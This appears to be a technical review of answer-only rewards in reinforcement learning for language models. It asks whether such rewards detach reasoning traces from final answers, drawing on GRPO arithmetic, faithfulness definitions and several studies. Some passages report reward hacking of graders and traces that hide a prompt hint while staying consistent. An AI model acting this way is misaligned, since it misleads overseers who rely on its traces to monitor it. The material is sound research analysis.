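# When rewarding only the reference answer separates a model's reasoning from its final answer

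## How a model is rewarded for matching a reference answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. The model reads a question, writes out some reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then gives an answer. A program compares this answer with the reference answer, which is stored with the question in the training data, and turns the comparison into a number, the reward. A training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more probable. This reward is answer-only, meaning that it depends on the final answer's agreement with the reference and not on the trace.

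Researchers disagree about how rewarding only the final answer affects a model's reasoning. Some argue that it weakens the link between trace and answer, because a model can be rewarded even when its trace is empty, incomplete or inconsistent with its answer. Others argue that it is enough to teach a model to reason, because good reasoning is the most reliable way to answer hard questions correctly. A third group thinks the effect depends on the task.

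### Marking the answer

Much of the later work follows a recipe from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without the usual earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given text such as worked solutions. The company used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The total reward gave equal weight to an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward checked the answer. In mathematics, a rule read the result from a box and compared it with the reference, and in programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The format reward checked that the reasoning was inside its tags, regardless of its content. The company didn't use neural networks to grade answers or reasoning steps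 because it had found that such graders invite reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task.

Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the trace, $y$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the reference. The simplest answer-only reward is exact match:

$$R_{\text{match}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The trace $z$ does not appear in the formula. Real checkers are slightly less strict and accept 1.6 when the reference is 8/5, but they also evaluate only $y$.

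Something then has to convert the reward into a change in the model. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares each with the rest. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from an earlier copy of it. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question, but for a smaller example, suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct responses get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. If all four also earned a format reward of 1, the scores would be 2,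 2, 1 and 1, but the advantages would be the same. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

Suppose one of the two correct responses has a final answer that contradicts its reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example from work on models that take images as well as text, in which the model derives X = −11 in its trace but puts 10, the reference answer, in the box. The checker reads the box, so the response scores 1 and its advantage is +1, the same as that of a response whose derivation arrives at 10. GRPO applies the advantage to the whole response, so the update raises the probability of the derivation ending in −11 along with that of the correct answer. Conversely, if a careful derivation has a copying error in the last line, the whole response gets an advantage of −1.

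### When no program can check the answer

Exact match works when answers are short and regular enough for a rule to compare. Outside mathematics and code, they often aren't. In law, medicine or economics, one correct answer can be worded in many ways, and no model will reproduce a page-long proof word for word. One remedy is to have a second language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three drawbacks: the method needs a strong judge, the judge takes up memory throughout training, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

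Their alternative, VeriFree, does away with the judge. The model writes a trace, the training program pastes the reference answer in after it, and the reward is the probability that the model itself gives to that reference:

$$R_{\text{prob}} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current parameters $\theta$, and the bar means "given". Rewards in this family are called reference-likelihood rewards. They require the model to produce only a trace during training, not an answer. If the model would give the reference answer eight times in ten after a certain trace, exact match gives a reward of 1 on eight draws and 0 on the other two, while VeriFree gives 0.8 every time. The average rewards are equal as long as only one string counts as correct. Zhou and colleagues proved that, under this condition, VeriFree's estimate of the update has a variance no larger than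 that of exact match.

A difficulty comes from how the probability of a whole answer is built up. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One unlikely token, perhaps a synonym the model would not have chosen, drags the whole product down. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, therefore averaged over the $T$ tokens of the reference:

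$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

where $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the reference tokens before the current one. The other main option is to keep the product and take its logarithm, which turns it into a sum:

$$R_{\text{log}} = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-token reference. After one trace the tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9; after another they have 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The four rewards come out like this:

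| Reward | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (chance of scoring 1) | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 |

A small change in one token's probability can multiply the probability of the whole reference by five while barely changing the average token probability. Whether this stability is useful depends on which token changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, point out that easy tokens can dominate the average, so that a trivial or even empty reasoning trace earns nearly the full reward. Suppose a reference has nine boilerplate tokens with probability 0.99 and one token that requires reasoning, with probability 0.05. The average is already 0.90. A trace that solves the problem and raises the hard token to 0.95 increases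 the average only to 0.99, while the product rises from 0.05 to 0.87.

A worse defect of the plain probability is that it becomes tiny for long answers. If each token of a 200-token proof has a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A better trace that raises every token to 0.91 makes the proof nine times as probable, but the reward is still only about 6 × 10⁻⁹, so the update is negligible. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would magnify such differences, but the usual implementations of this reward only subtract an average. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −21.1 and −18.9, which differ enough for a training algorithm to use.

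In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model of about three billion parameters, on theorem proofs and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the reference text. Training with the probability reward left perplexity unchanged at 3.62. Training with the log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, but the reasoning traces nearly disappeared. The log-probability reward resembles the objective of ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, and the reward's gradient contains a term that trains the model directly on the reference answer, whatever the trace was like.

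A question can also make its reference answer probable before the model has reasoned, as when the choice is between yes and no. RLPR corrects for this by computing a second score, $r'$, for the reference without a reasoning trace, and rewarding only the improvement, $r - r'$, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Every response to one question has the same $r'$, so in an algorithm that compares responses within a group, the subtraction cancels out except where clipping sets the reward to zero for traces that did worse than no trace. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), adds that the subtraction controls for a baseline association but does not identify a causal effect of the trace.

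The likelihood rewards condition on the trace $z$, so the reward in the −11 case is the probability that the model answers 10 after deriving −11. If the model's answers depend on its traces, this probability is small and the trace gets little reward. But if the model works out the answer from the question and ignores the trace, the probability is high, and the bad trace gets as much reward as a good one. Exact match behaves the same way on average. Whether an answer-only reward discourages contradictory reasoning therefore depends on how much the model was already using its reasoning.

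One more design avoids both rules and probabilities. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, describe a method named RARO, which learns from expert demonstrations alone. A critic receives a question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the model, and has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns 1 for being right. The model earns

$$R_{\text{policy}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the critic takes the model's answer for the expert's} \\ \tau & \text{if the critic declares a tie} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

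with $\tau$ a number between 0 and 1 (the critic has a tie reward of its own). One language model plays both parts and improves at both together. This makes it possible to train on something like poetry, where a reference poem is only one of countless good ones. The critic compares answers and never receives the trace, so RARO too judges the answer alone.

### How a trace comes apart from its answer

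Critics of these rewards worry that a model's reasoning trace may be missing, not support the answer given, or have no effect on it. Detachment is a general name for these problems.

The model may skip the reasoning. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models on proofs with the log-probability reward, the reasoning traces shrank to between 5 and 10 tokens, including formatting.

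Rewarding only the reference answer may cut the reasoning short. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on a set of puzzles, including one about manipulating matrices. On the matrix puzzle, accuracy could improve while the reasoning traces collapsed into high-level or unfinished plans that named the operations to perform but never showed an intermediate matrix.

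The reasoning may instead be inconsistent with the answer, as with −11 and 10. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, under which a trace is inconsistent if it points to a different answer or gives no substantive evidence for the answer given. Its automatic judge also labels a trace inconsistent when it cannot extract a conclusion from it. An inconsistency rate measured this way is therefore not directly comparable with one that counts only contradictions.

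A model's reasoning can also be detached from its answer without the text showing it. The trace can be complete, correct and consistent with the answer, even though the model would have given the same answer without it.

### Four properties of a trace

"Does the reasoning match the answer?" runs together at least four questions, and experiments that seem to disagree have sometimes measured different ones.

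Consistency means that the trace supports the model's answer. A trace that ends "so x = 10" and is followed by the answer 10 is consistent, unlike the −11 trace. Anyone can check this by reading the trace and the answer, without access to the model.

Causal use means that changing the trace would change the answer or its probability. Reading the trace cannot establish this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12. The model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right total. The line with the 16 evidently did not determine the answer. To test a whole trace, experimenters have to intervene, for instance by cutting it off early and checking whether the answer changes.

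A trace is sufficient if someone else could recover the answer from it alone. "Rotate the matrix, then remove the second row" fails because the matrix appears only in the question. Yu and colleagues, in the same study of outcome rewards, test sufficiency by deleting the answer from the trace and asking a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer twice, once with the question and once without. If the two replies agree, the trace counts as sufficient. They admit that the test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing. They also explain that sufficiency and causal use can occur separately, because a model may write a derivation that others could check line by line but that did not affect its answer, or its answer may depend heavily on notes too vague for anyone else to follow.

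Faithfulness is a stricter requirement than any of these, because the trace must report the factors that really produced the answer. The triangle's perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, but suppose the prompt contains a false hint that the sum is 32. Barez and colleagues note that a model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. That trace is consistent, and a reader could recover 32 from it. It could also pass for causal use, since editing the last line might well change the answer. It is still unfaithful because it omits the hint that led the model to answer 32. On their account, a faithful trace need not record every internal computation, but it must include the causally important ones.

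Papers define faithfulness differently. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark, defines it as consistency plus causal influence, a standard the triangle trace might meet. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) require sufficiency, causal use (which they call necessity) and completeness, meaning that once the trace is known, the prompt holds almost no further information about the answer. The hidden hint case fails on completeness. The stricter definition is surely better for overseeing a model, because an overseer is looking for hints or shortcuts that the trace leaves out.

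A detached trace can lead people who read traces to check a model's work or catch it misbehaving to approve an answer for reasons that had no part in producing it. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning use a method or make a safety argument that depends on the trace reflecting the model's actual computation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that being able to see a trace does not establish that it is faithful or that a monitor could use it to detect the behaviour in question.

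## The case that answer-only rewards weaken reasoning's link to the answer

Critics of answer-only rewards argue that nothing in the reward keeps a model's reasoning connected to its final answer. Most of their argument is about the arithmetic of training, so readers can follow it before seeing any measurements.

### Equal rewards for unequal traces

The trace that derived −11 before the answer 10 received the same reward as a sound trace, and any other trace followed by 10 would too. Swapping one of these traces for another changes neither the reward nor any advantage in the group, so the reward does not directly favour a trace that supports the answer.

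*VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO can't separate the steps that led to the answer from incidental or spurious ones, because it applies the same advantage to the whole response. If a response reaches the correct answer but contains a false line that the model never used, the update reinforces that line too.

Training also does not correct bad reasoning traces once the model answers a question reliably, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in the group is correct.

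The argument so far applies to single responses. Sound traces could still earn more reward on average if they lead to correct answers more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) presents a theorem to that effect, which supports the opposing case.

### Training the answer without the trace

With the log-probability reward, critics have a further argument, because training also works on the reference answer directly. The quantity to maximise is the average reward over the traces the model might write:

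$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \, \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear twice, once in the probability of writing the trace and once in the probability of the reference after it. Differentiating the product therefore gives two terms. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, Kwiatkowski and colleagues can write the result as an average over sampled traces:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z \big[ \underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{trains the trace}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)}_{\text{trains the answer}} \big]$$

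The trace term is ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the reference answer has probability 0.5 after one trace and 0.1 after another, giving log-probability rewards of −0.69 and −2.30. Subtracting their average leaves +0.80 and −0.80 without changing the expected gradient, so the model becomes more likely to write the first trace and less likely to write the second.

The answer term raises the probability of the reference answer after both traces, including the bad one, without making that comparison. This is supervised fine-tuning with the trace as extra text in the prompt.

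Suppose the model ignores its traces and gives the reference a probability of 0.2 whatever it has written. All the rewards are equal, so the trace term averages to zero, while the answer term keeps raising the 0.2. The model gets better at answering the question without getting better at reasoning. The answer term could also push a model closer to ignoring its traces. If it raised the probabilities in the earlier example from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.8, the gap between the two rewards would shrink from 1.61 to 0.12, and the model would gain much less from writing the better trace.

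The plain probability reward also has an answer term, but it is multiplied by the reference's current probability. At a probability of 0.1, the term is a tenth as strong as it is under the log-probability reward, and for a long proof it has almost no strength. Only the log-probability reward therefore trains the model strongly and directly on the reference.

When their models' traces collapsed on theorem proofs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues wondered whether the answer term was overpowering the trace term. An untrained model had predicted a reference proof better straight after the question than after its own trace. So, as a warm start, they had Llama 3.2 3B write traces and trained it to produce the reference proofs after them, without training the traces themselves. They then switched to the log-probability reward. Traces now settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5, but the model predicted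 the proofs no better than one fine-tuned on them with no trace, so the longer traces seem to have contributed little.

The answer term can't be enough to detach reasoning from the answer by itself, though. With the same reward, the same model and the same two terms in the gradient, Kwiatkowski and colleagues got 43.3% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, compared with 14.4% from fine-tuning on the answers without a trace. The model still came to rely on steps it could only do by writing them out.

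### Lucky answers

Exact match has no term that trains on the reference directly, but it can reward a bad trace by luck. If $k$ responses in a group of $N$ are correct, GRPO's formula reduces to

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}$$

For a group of eight, this gives:

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
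| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A correct answer gets the largest advantage when correct answers are rare. That makes sense if the reasoning trace found the solution, but if the model guessed, the same advantage reinforces whatever it happened to write before guessing.

*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures the error by comparing the actual advantages with those the group would have received if the checker had marked the lucky response wrong. If that response was the only success in a group of eight, the corrected group has eight failures and every advantage should be zero. The lucky response therefore causes the entire update, including the small penalties on the other seven. The paper reports a total error across the group of 5.31 for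 this case and 3.32 for a group with four successes, one of them lucky, a difference of 60%. But its own formula gives about 3.55 for the second group, so the difference is nearer 50%.

They then tested how well GRPO tolerates incorrect rewards by flipping rewards at random during training on maths problems. Flipping 10% of rewards slowed learning, and with 20% flipped, GRPO made no meaningful progress in the first 100 steps. But random flips are a poor proxy for rewarding flawed reasoning, because they reward wrong answers and penalise right ones. When flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer, reinforcing it need not hurt accuracy in the same way.

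Their remedy, S-GRPO, shrinks the advantages in lopsided groups. Assuming 10% of marks are wrong, the lone success's advantage falls from 2.65 to about 1.11. At 15%, the group has no effect on training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.0% accuracy on four maths benchmarks after S-GRPO and 51.5% after ordinary GRPO. This is decent evidence that lone successes are an unreliable training signal, but Shen and colleagues did not measure whether the traces supported the answers more often.

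Shen and colleagues describe a striking failure. A polynomial of degree 5 equals $n/(n^2-1)$ for every whole number $n$ from 2 to 7, and the question asks for its value at 8. A model trained with GRPO wrote a meaningless interpolation formula and answered 8/63, which is the value of $n/(n^2-1)$ at $n=8$. The right answer is 3/56. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write gibberish because training rewarded it when it happened to lead to the right answer. That's possible, but this answer was wrong, and we can't tell from one example whether the model already wrote like this before training.

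How often a lone success is a guess depends a lot on the kind of answer. A model guessing blindly among four options will get at least one of eight responses right about 90% of the time, but if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the chance is below 1%. There is also some evidence that rare successes tend to be more thoughtful. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) sorted correct responses by how many of the five in their group were correct, and compared how closely they resembled thinking-style text. Lone successes had a "think win rate" of 57.8%, against 40.5% for correct responses in groups with four successes. A response can resemble thinking without its reasoning supporting the answer, but the result counts against the view that the largest advantages go mostly to lucky guesses.

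The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if every trace has the same chance of a correct answer, each one's expected advantage is zero. On average, a bad trace then loses as much from unlucky groups as it gains from lucky ones. This noise makes training slow and erratic but doesn't steadily favour bad reasoning.

### When a trace and its answer deserve opposite credit

Even when a model isn't guessing, one answer is weak evidence about the quality of the trace before it, because the same trace can lead to both good and bad answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, measured this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text. For each question, the model wrote four traces and four separate answers after each trace. A trace's value was the average reward of its four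 answers. The researchers computed the traces' advantages by comparing the four values, and the answers' advantages by comparing all sixteen rewards.

Suppose the sixteen rewards average 0.5, and the answers after one trace score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The trace's value is the average of those four scores, 0.65, so its advantage is positive, but the last answer's advantage is negative. Ordinary GRPO draws only one answer per trace. If it drew the answer that scored 0.2, it would penalise a trace that usually leads to good answers.

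The two advantages had opposite signs for 25.65% of answers when the task was to predict a robot arm's path, and for 24.83% when it was to draw a box around an object. These figures measure how often a single answer gives its trace credit of the wrong sign. They are not the share of traces that contradict their answers, because the prompts for both tasks told the model not to state any answer or conclusion in the trace, so there was usually little to contradict. The rewards were also graded by how close the path or box was to the reference, so a slightly misplaced box could put an answer below average.

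Sampling more traces doesn't cure this. Wang and colleagues show that, with $M$ answers per trace, the variance of a trace's advantage approaches a floor as the number of traces grows:

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{M \, \sigma_\pi^2}$$

Here $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance of the reward among answers to the same trace, and $\sigma_\pi^2$ is the variance of the true average reward across traces. The formula is an approximation that drops smaller terms. The less a trace affects the answer, the smaller $\sigma_\pi^2$ becomes and the noisier the trace's credit gets. A model that has begun to ignore its reasoning therefore also gets a worse signal for improving that reasoning.

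Sampling more answers per trace helps. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 62.5% after training with four traces and one answer each, 65.1% with sixteen traces and one answer each, and 70.6% with four traces and four answers each. In maths, however, the "trace" was only a plan without calculations, and the model redid all its working for each answer. The gain comes from judging plans more accurately, so it is little evidence of whether a finished derivation determines the answer.

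### Unsupported steps in correct answers

The most direct evidence that answer-only training can make traces worse comes from open-book question answering, where a model must answer from a supplied passage. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check every sentence of a trace against the passage. They counted a trace as supported only if no sentence contradicted the passage or added information to it, but they did not count remarks like "Wait, I need to think" against the trace.

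Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave supported answers to 67.4% of questions on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its traces were supported throughout. Much of a trace may have no bearing on the answer, so Nie and colleagues also checked the most important steps separately. They started with the sentence whose removal made the answer least predictable, then found the earlier sentence that mattered most to that one, and repeated this until they reached the passage. These key steps were all supported in only 39.1% of traces.

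They then trained the model with GRPO on 8,000 questions from two other datasets, sampling 16 responses per question and rewarding only correct answers. During training, the share of supported answers on NewsQA rose, but the share of fully supported traces fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that GRPO worsens unsupported reasoning in traces with correct answers because it rewards all such traces, including those with unsupported reasoning.

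The finding fits the critics' argument, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The curves for traces and answers include responses with incorrect answers. The share of fully supported traces started at 6%, so it had little room to fall. The share also depends on trace length. If each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a 20-sentence trace will be fully supported 12% of the time and a 40-sentence trace only 1.5%. Training could therefore lower the share by making traces longer, without making any sentence less reliable.

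In the same study, however, 21% of the sentences in the untrained model's traces were unsupported when the answer was correct, against 41% when it was wrong. Rewarding correct answers should therefore favour better-supported traces to some degree. The pattern of answers improving while traces worsen also may not be general. When Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, the share of supported answers on NewsQA fell too, from 92.0% to 81.7%.

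Nie and colleagues also tested whether unsupported steps do harm later. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions designed to exploit the false statements in traces that had led to correct answers, and the untrained DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of them. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors out of every five. Still, it shows that a mistake that doesn't affect one answer can reflect a misreading that harms another. Answer-only training with GRPO raised the share of supported answers on these questions from 40.5% to 52.9%, so it evidently corrected some of the misreadings. The researchers' own method, which also rewards steps the passage supports, raised the share to 65.5%.

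### Permission and pressure

The critics are right that an answer-only reward allows a model's reasoning to separate from its answer, but the invariance argument doesn't show that the reward causes this. Training would push a model away from using its reasoning only if responses that bypass the reasoning received higher rewards on average than responses that use it.

A model might sometimes derive its answer through its written reasoning, and sometimes write loosely relevant reasoning but answer without relying on it. If both methods are right 60% of the time, an answer-only reward favours neither, and the mix will depend on chance and on how the model wrote before training. If derived answers are right 80% of the time and the others 60%, the reward favours derivation, even though it scores only the final answer. It favours the other method only when that method is right more often, which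 could happen if the model can already produce the answer without reasoning and a long derivation adds chances for error.

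## The case that answer-only rewards are enough to teach reasoning

Defenders of answer-only rewards think good reasoning usually raises the chance of a right answer, so rewarding the answer is enough to make such reasoning more common. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) similarly describes training as a search for the reasoning traces most useful for reaching a high-reward answer.

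### Why sound traces earn more on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assume that a model is more likely to answer a given question correctly after a correct trace than after an incorrect one. A correct trace is one whose steps are accurate and lead to the reference answer. They think this assumption is reasonable because pretraining gives models a strong sense of which conclusions follow from which arguments.

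Let $p$ be the share of traces that are correct, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, and $\beta$ the chance after an incorrect one. In a large group, GRPO's expected advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct trace}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect trace}] = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, correct traces have a positive expected advantage and incorrect traces a negative one, so training should make correct traces more probable.

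Suppose 40% of a model's traces are correct. If it answers correctly after 90% of those and after 30% of the rest, the average reward is 0.54 and $\sigma$ is about 0.50. The first row below gives the resulting advantages, and the other rows change the two success rates:

| Success after a correct trace | Success after an incorrect trace | Advantage of a correct trace | Advantage of an incorrect trace |
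|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.72 | −0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.13 | +0.08 |

When the model does almost as well after bad reasoning as after good reasoning, training barely favours good reasoning. In the last row, the assumption fails and training favours the incorrect traces.

These are averages, and some flawed traces reach the right answer much more often than others. Suppose that, in the first row, half of the incorrect traces lead to the right answer 60% of the time and the other half never do. The more successful half has an expected advantage of +0.12, so training reinforces it at first. Once the model's overall success rate passes 60%, that advantage turns negative. But a flawed method that always gives the right answer never has a negative advantage, so the reward does not remove it. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall as training corrects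 the model's mistakes, but selection tends to raise it, because the flawed traces that survive longest are those that most often reach the right answer.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a base model may have biases or false beliefs that happen to lead to right answers, and that training could then reinforce them. They suspect this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

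### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues also wanted to settle a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. The usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. Earlier tests found that when K is large, models without RLVR training catch up with RLVR-trained ones and sometimes overtake them. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

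But a model with enough attempts can also guess the right answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. On an AIME question about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

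CoT-Pass@K counts a response as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. If a model gives four responses, and two have the right answer but only one of those also has sound reasoning, the chance that two responses drawn at random include at least one correct response is 0.83 under Pass@2 and 0.50 under CoT-Pass@2. To judge the reasoning, Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which checked each response's reasoning three times. They reported results for reasoning that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three.

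They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on about 17,000 maths problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. There was also no distinct gap at large K on AIME when RLVR started from a seven-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The results therefore support the claim that RLVR can teach a base model sound reasoning, but not that it always adds to what a model can do.

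When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers with sound traces rose from the early steps onward but did not approach 100%. After 400 steps, the model gave the right answer nearly every time on most of the training questions it had mastered, but the median share of those right answers with sound reasoning was about 0.7. So on half of these questions, roughly 30% or more of the right answers followed a flawed trace. When every answer in a group is right, GRPO can no longer correct the remaining flawed traces.

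These figures depend on the judge. Repeating a check helps only if the errors are independent, and one model reading the same trace three times may make the same mistake each time. Wen and colleagues say their results could also mean that the trained model had learned to write traces in which this judge could find no error.

A second experiment avoids that problem by fine-tuning fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of RLVR and testing the copies on AIME. Copies trained on later traces did better, and one trained on the finished model's traces nearly matched that model's accuracy. Even among the traces the judge had rejected, later ones produced better copies. This is good evidence that the traces had improved in some way that helps solve problems, whether or not the judge could detect it.

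The improvement doesn't occur on every question. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind correct answers. On questions the paper classes as unlearnable, the quality of this reasoning did not effectively improve during training.

CoT-Pass@K also tests whether a trace is correct, not whether the model used it. The theorem assumes that the chance of a right answer differs between correct and incorrect traces. Since every response to a question starts from the same prompt, something in the trace must affect that chance. But it could be a single line, such as a guess written at the start, while the derivation has no effect on the answer.

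### A proof for one task

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task where the model must use its trace. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, receives a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains of $n$ points each, and a starting point in one chain. It has to name the last point of that chain. It may write other points first, and it stops when it names the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one.

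Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in one step. If the transformer can write points one at a time, a single layer is enough. The reward still doesn't specify how the model should reach the right end of the chain. The model can score close to 1 by walking straight there or by wandering back and forth for any length of time first.

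Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training still leads to the straight walk, provided that a fixed share of the questions are easy, meaning that they start within a fixed number of steps of the end. Training time then grows roughly with $n^2$, and the model learns to step forward from any starting point, including points much further from the end than the easy questions. If every question starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

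On long questions, an answer-only reward barely reflects whether the model has become better at individual steps. Once the model jumps to a distant point, its final answer is no better than a coin flip. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of such a jump and otherwise goes forward. From three steps from the answer, the model is right 86% of the time, and cutting the chance of a jump to 9% raises this to 88%. From 100 steps, the same improvement raises its success rate only from 50.001% to 50.004%.

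The proof covers a one-layer linear transformer with several simplifications, and it assumes that the model already prefers forward steps to backward ones. Like Wen and colleagues' theorem, it explains how training amplifies a useful tendency but doesn't explain how that tendency first appears.

To see whether the condition on the data mattered in a real language model, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding the final answer and the output format. They tested it on problems of complexity 15, a measure of how much reasoning a problem requires:

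| Training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Complexities 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Complexities 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on complexities 1 to 10 did far better on the test problems than the model trained only on problems of that difficulty, even though it was trained on no problems that hard. Training on only very simple problems also failed. On a version of the task with a single chain of dependent variables, a language model labelled 98 out of a set of 100 correct solutions from the trained model as tracing the chain back and then calculating forward along it.

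This is the clearest case of an answer-only reward producing reasoning that the model needs. But Ran-Milo and colleagues chose the task because it requires intermediate steps, and a model can answer many ordinary questions just as well without them.

Easy examples may not be enough for every kind of reasoning either. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with two mixtures of training data. In both, rewarding only the answer reduced performance on abductive problems (inferring an explanation from observations) to below its level before reinforcement learning. Giving 20% of the reward's weight to matching a reference trace restored performance.

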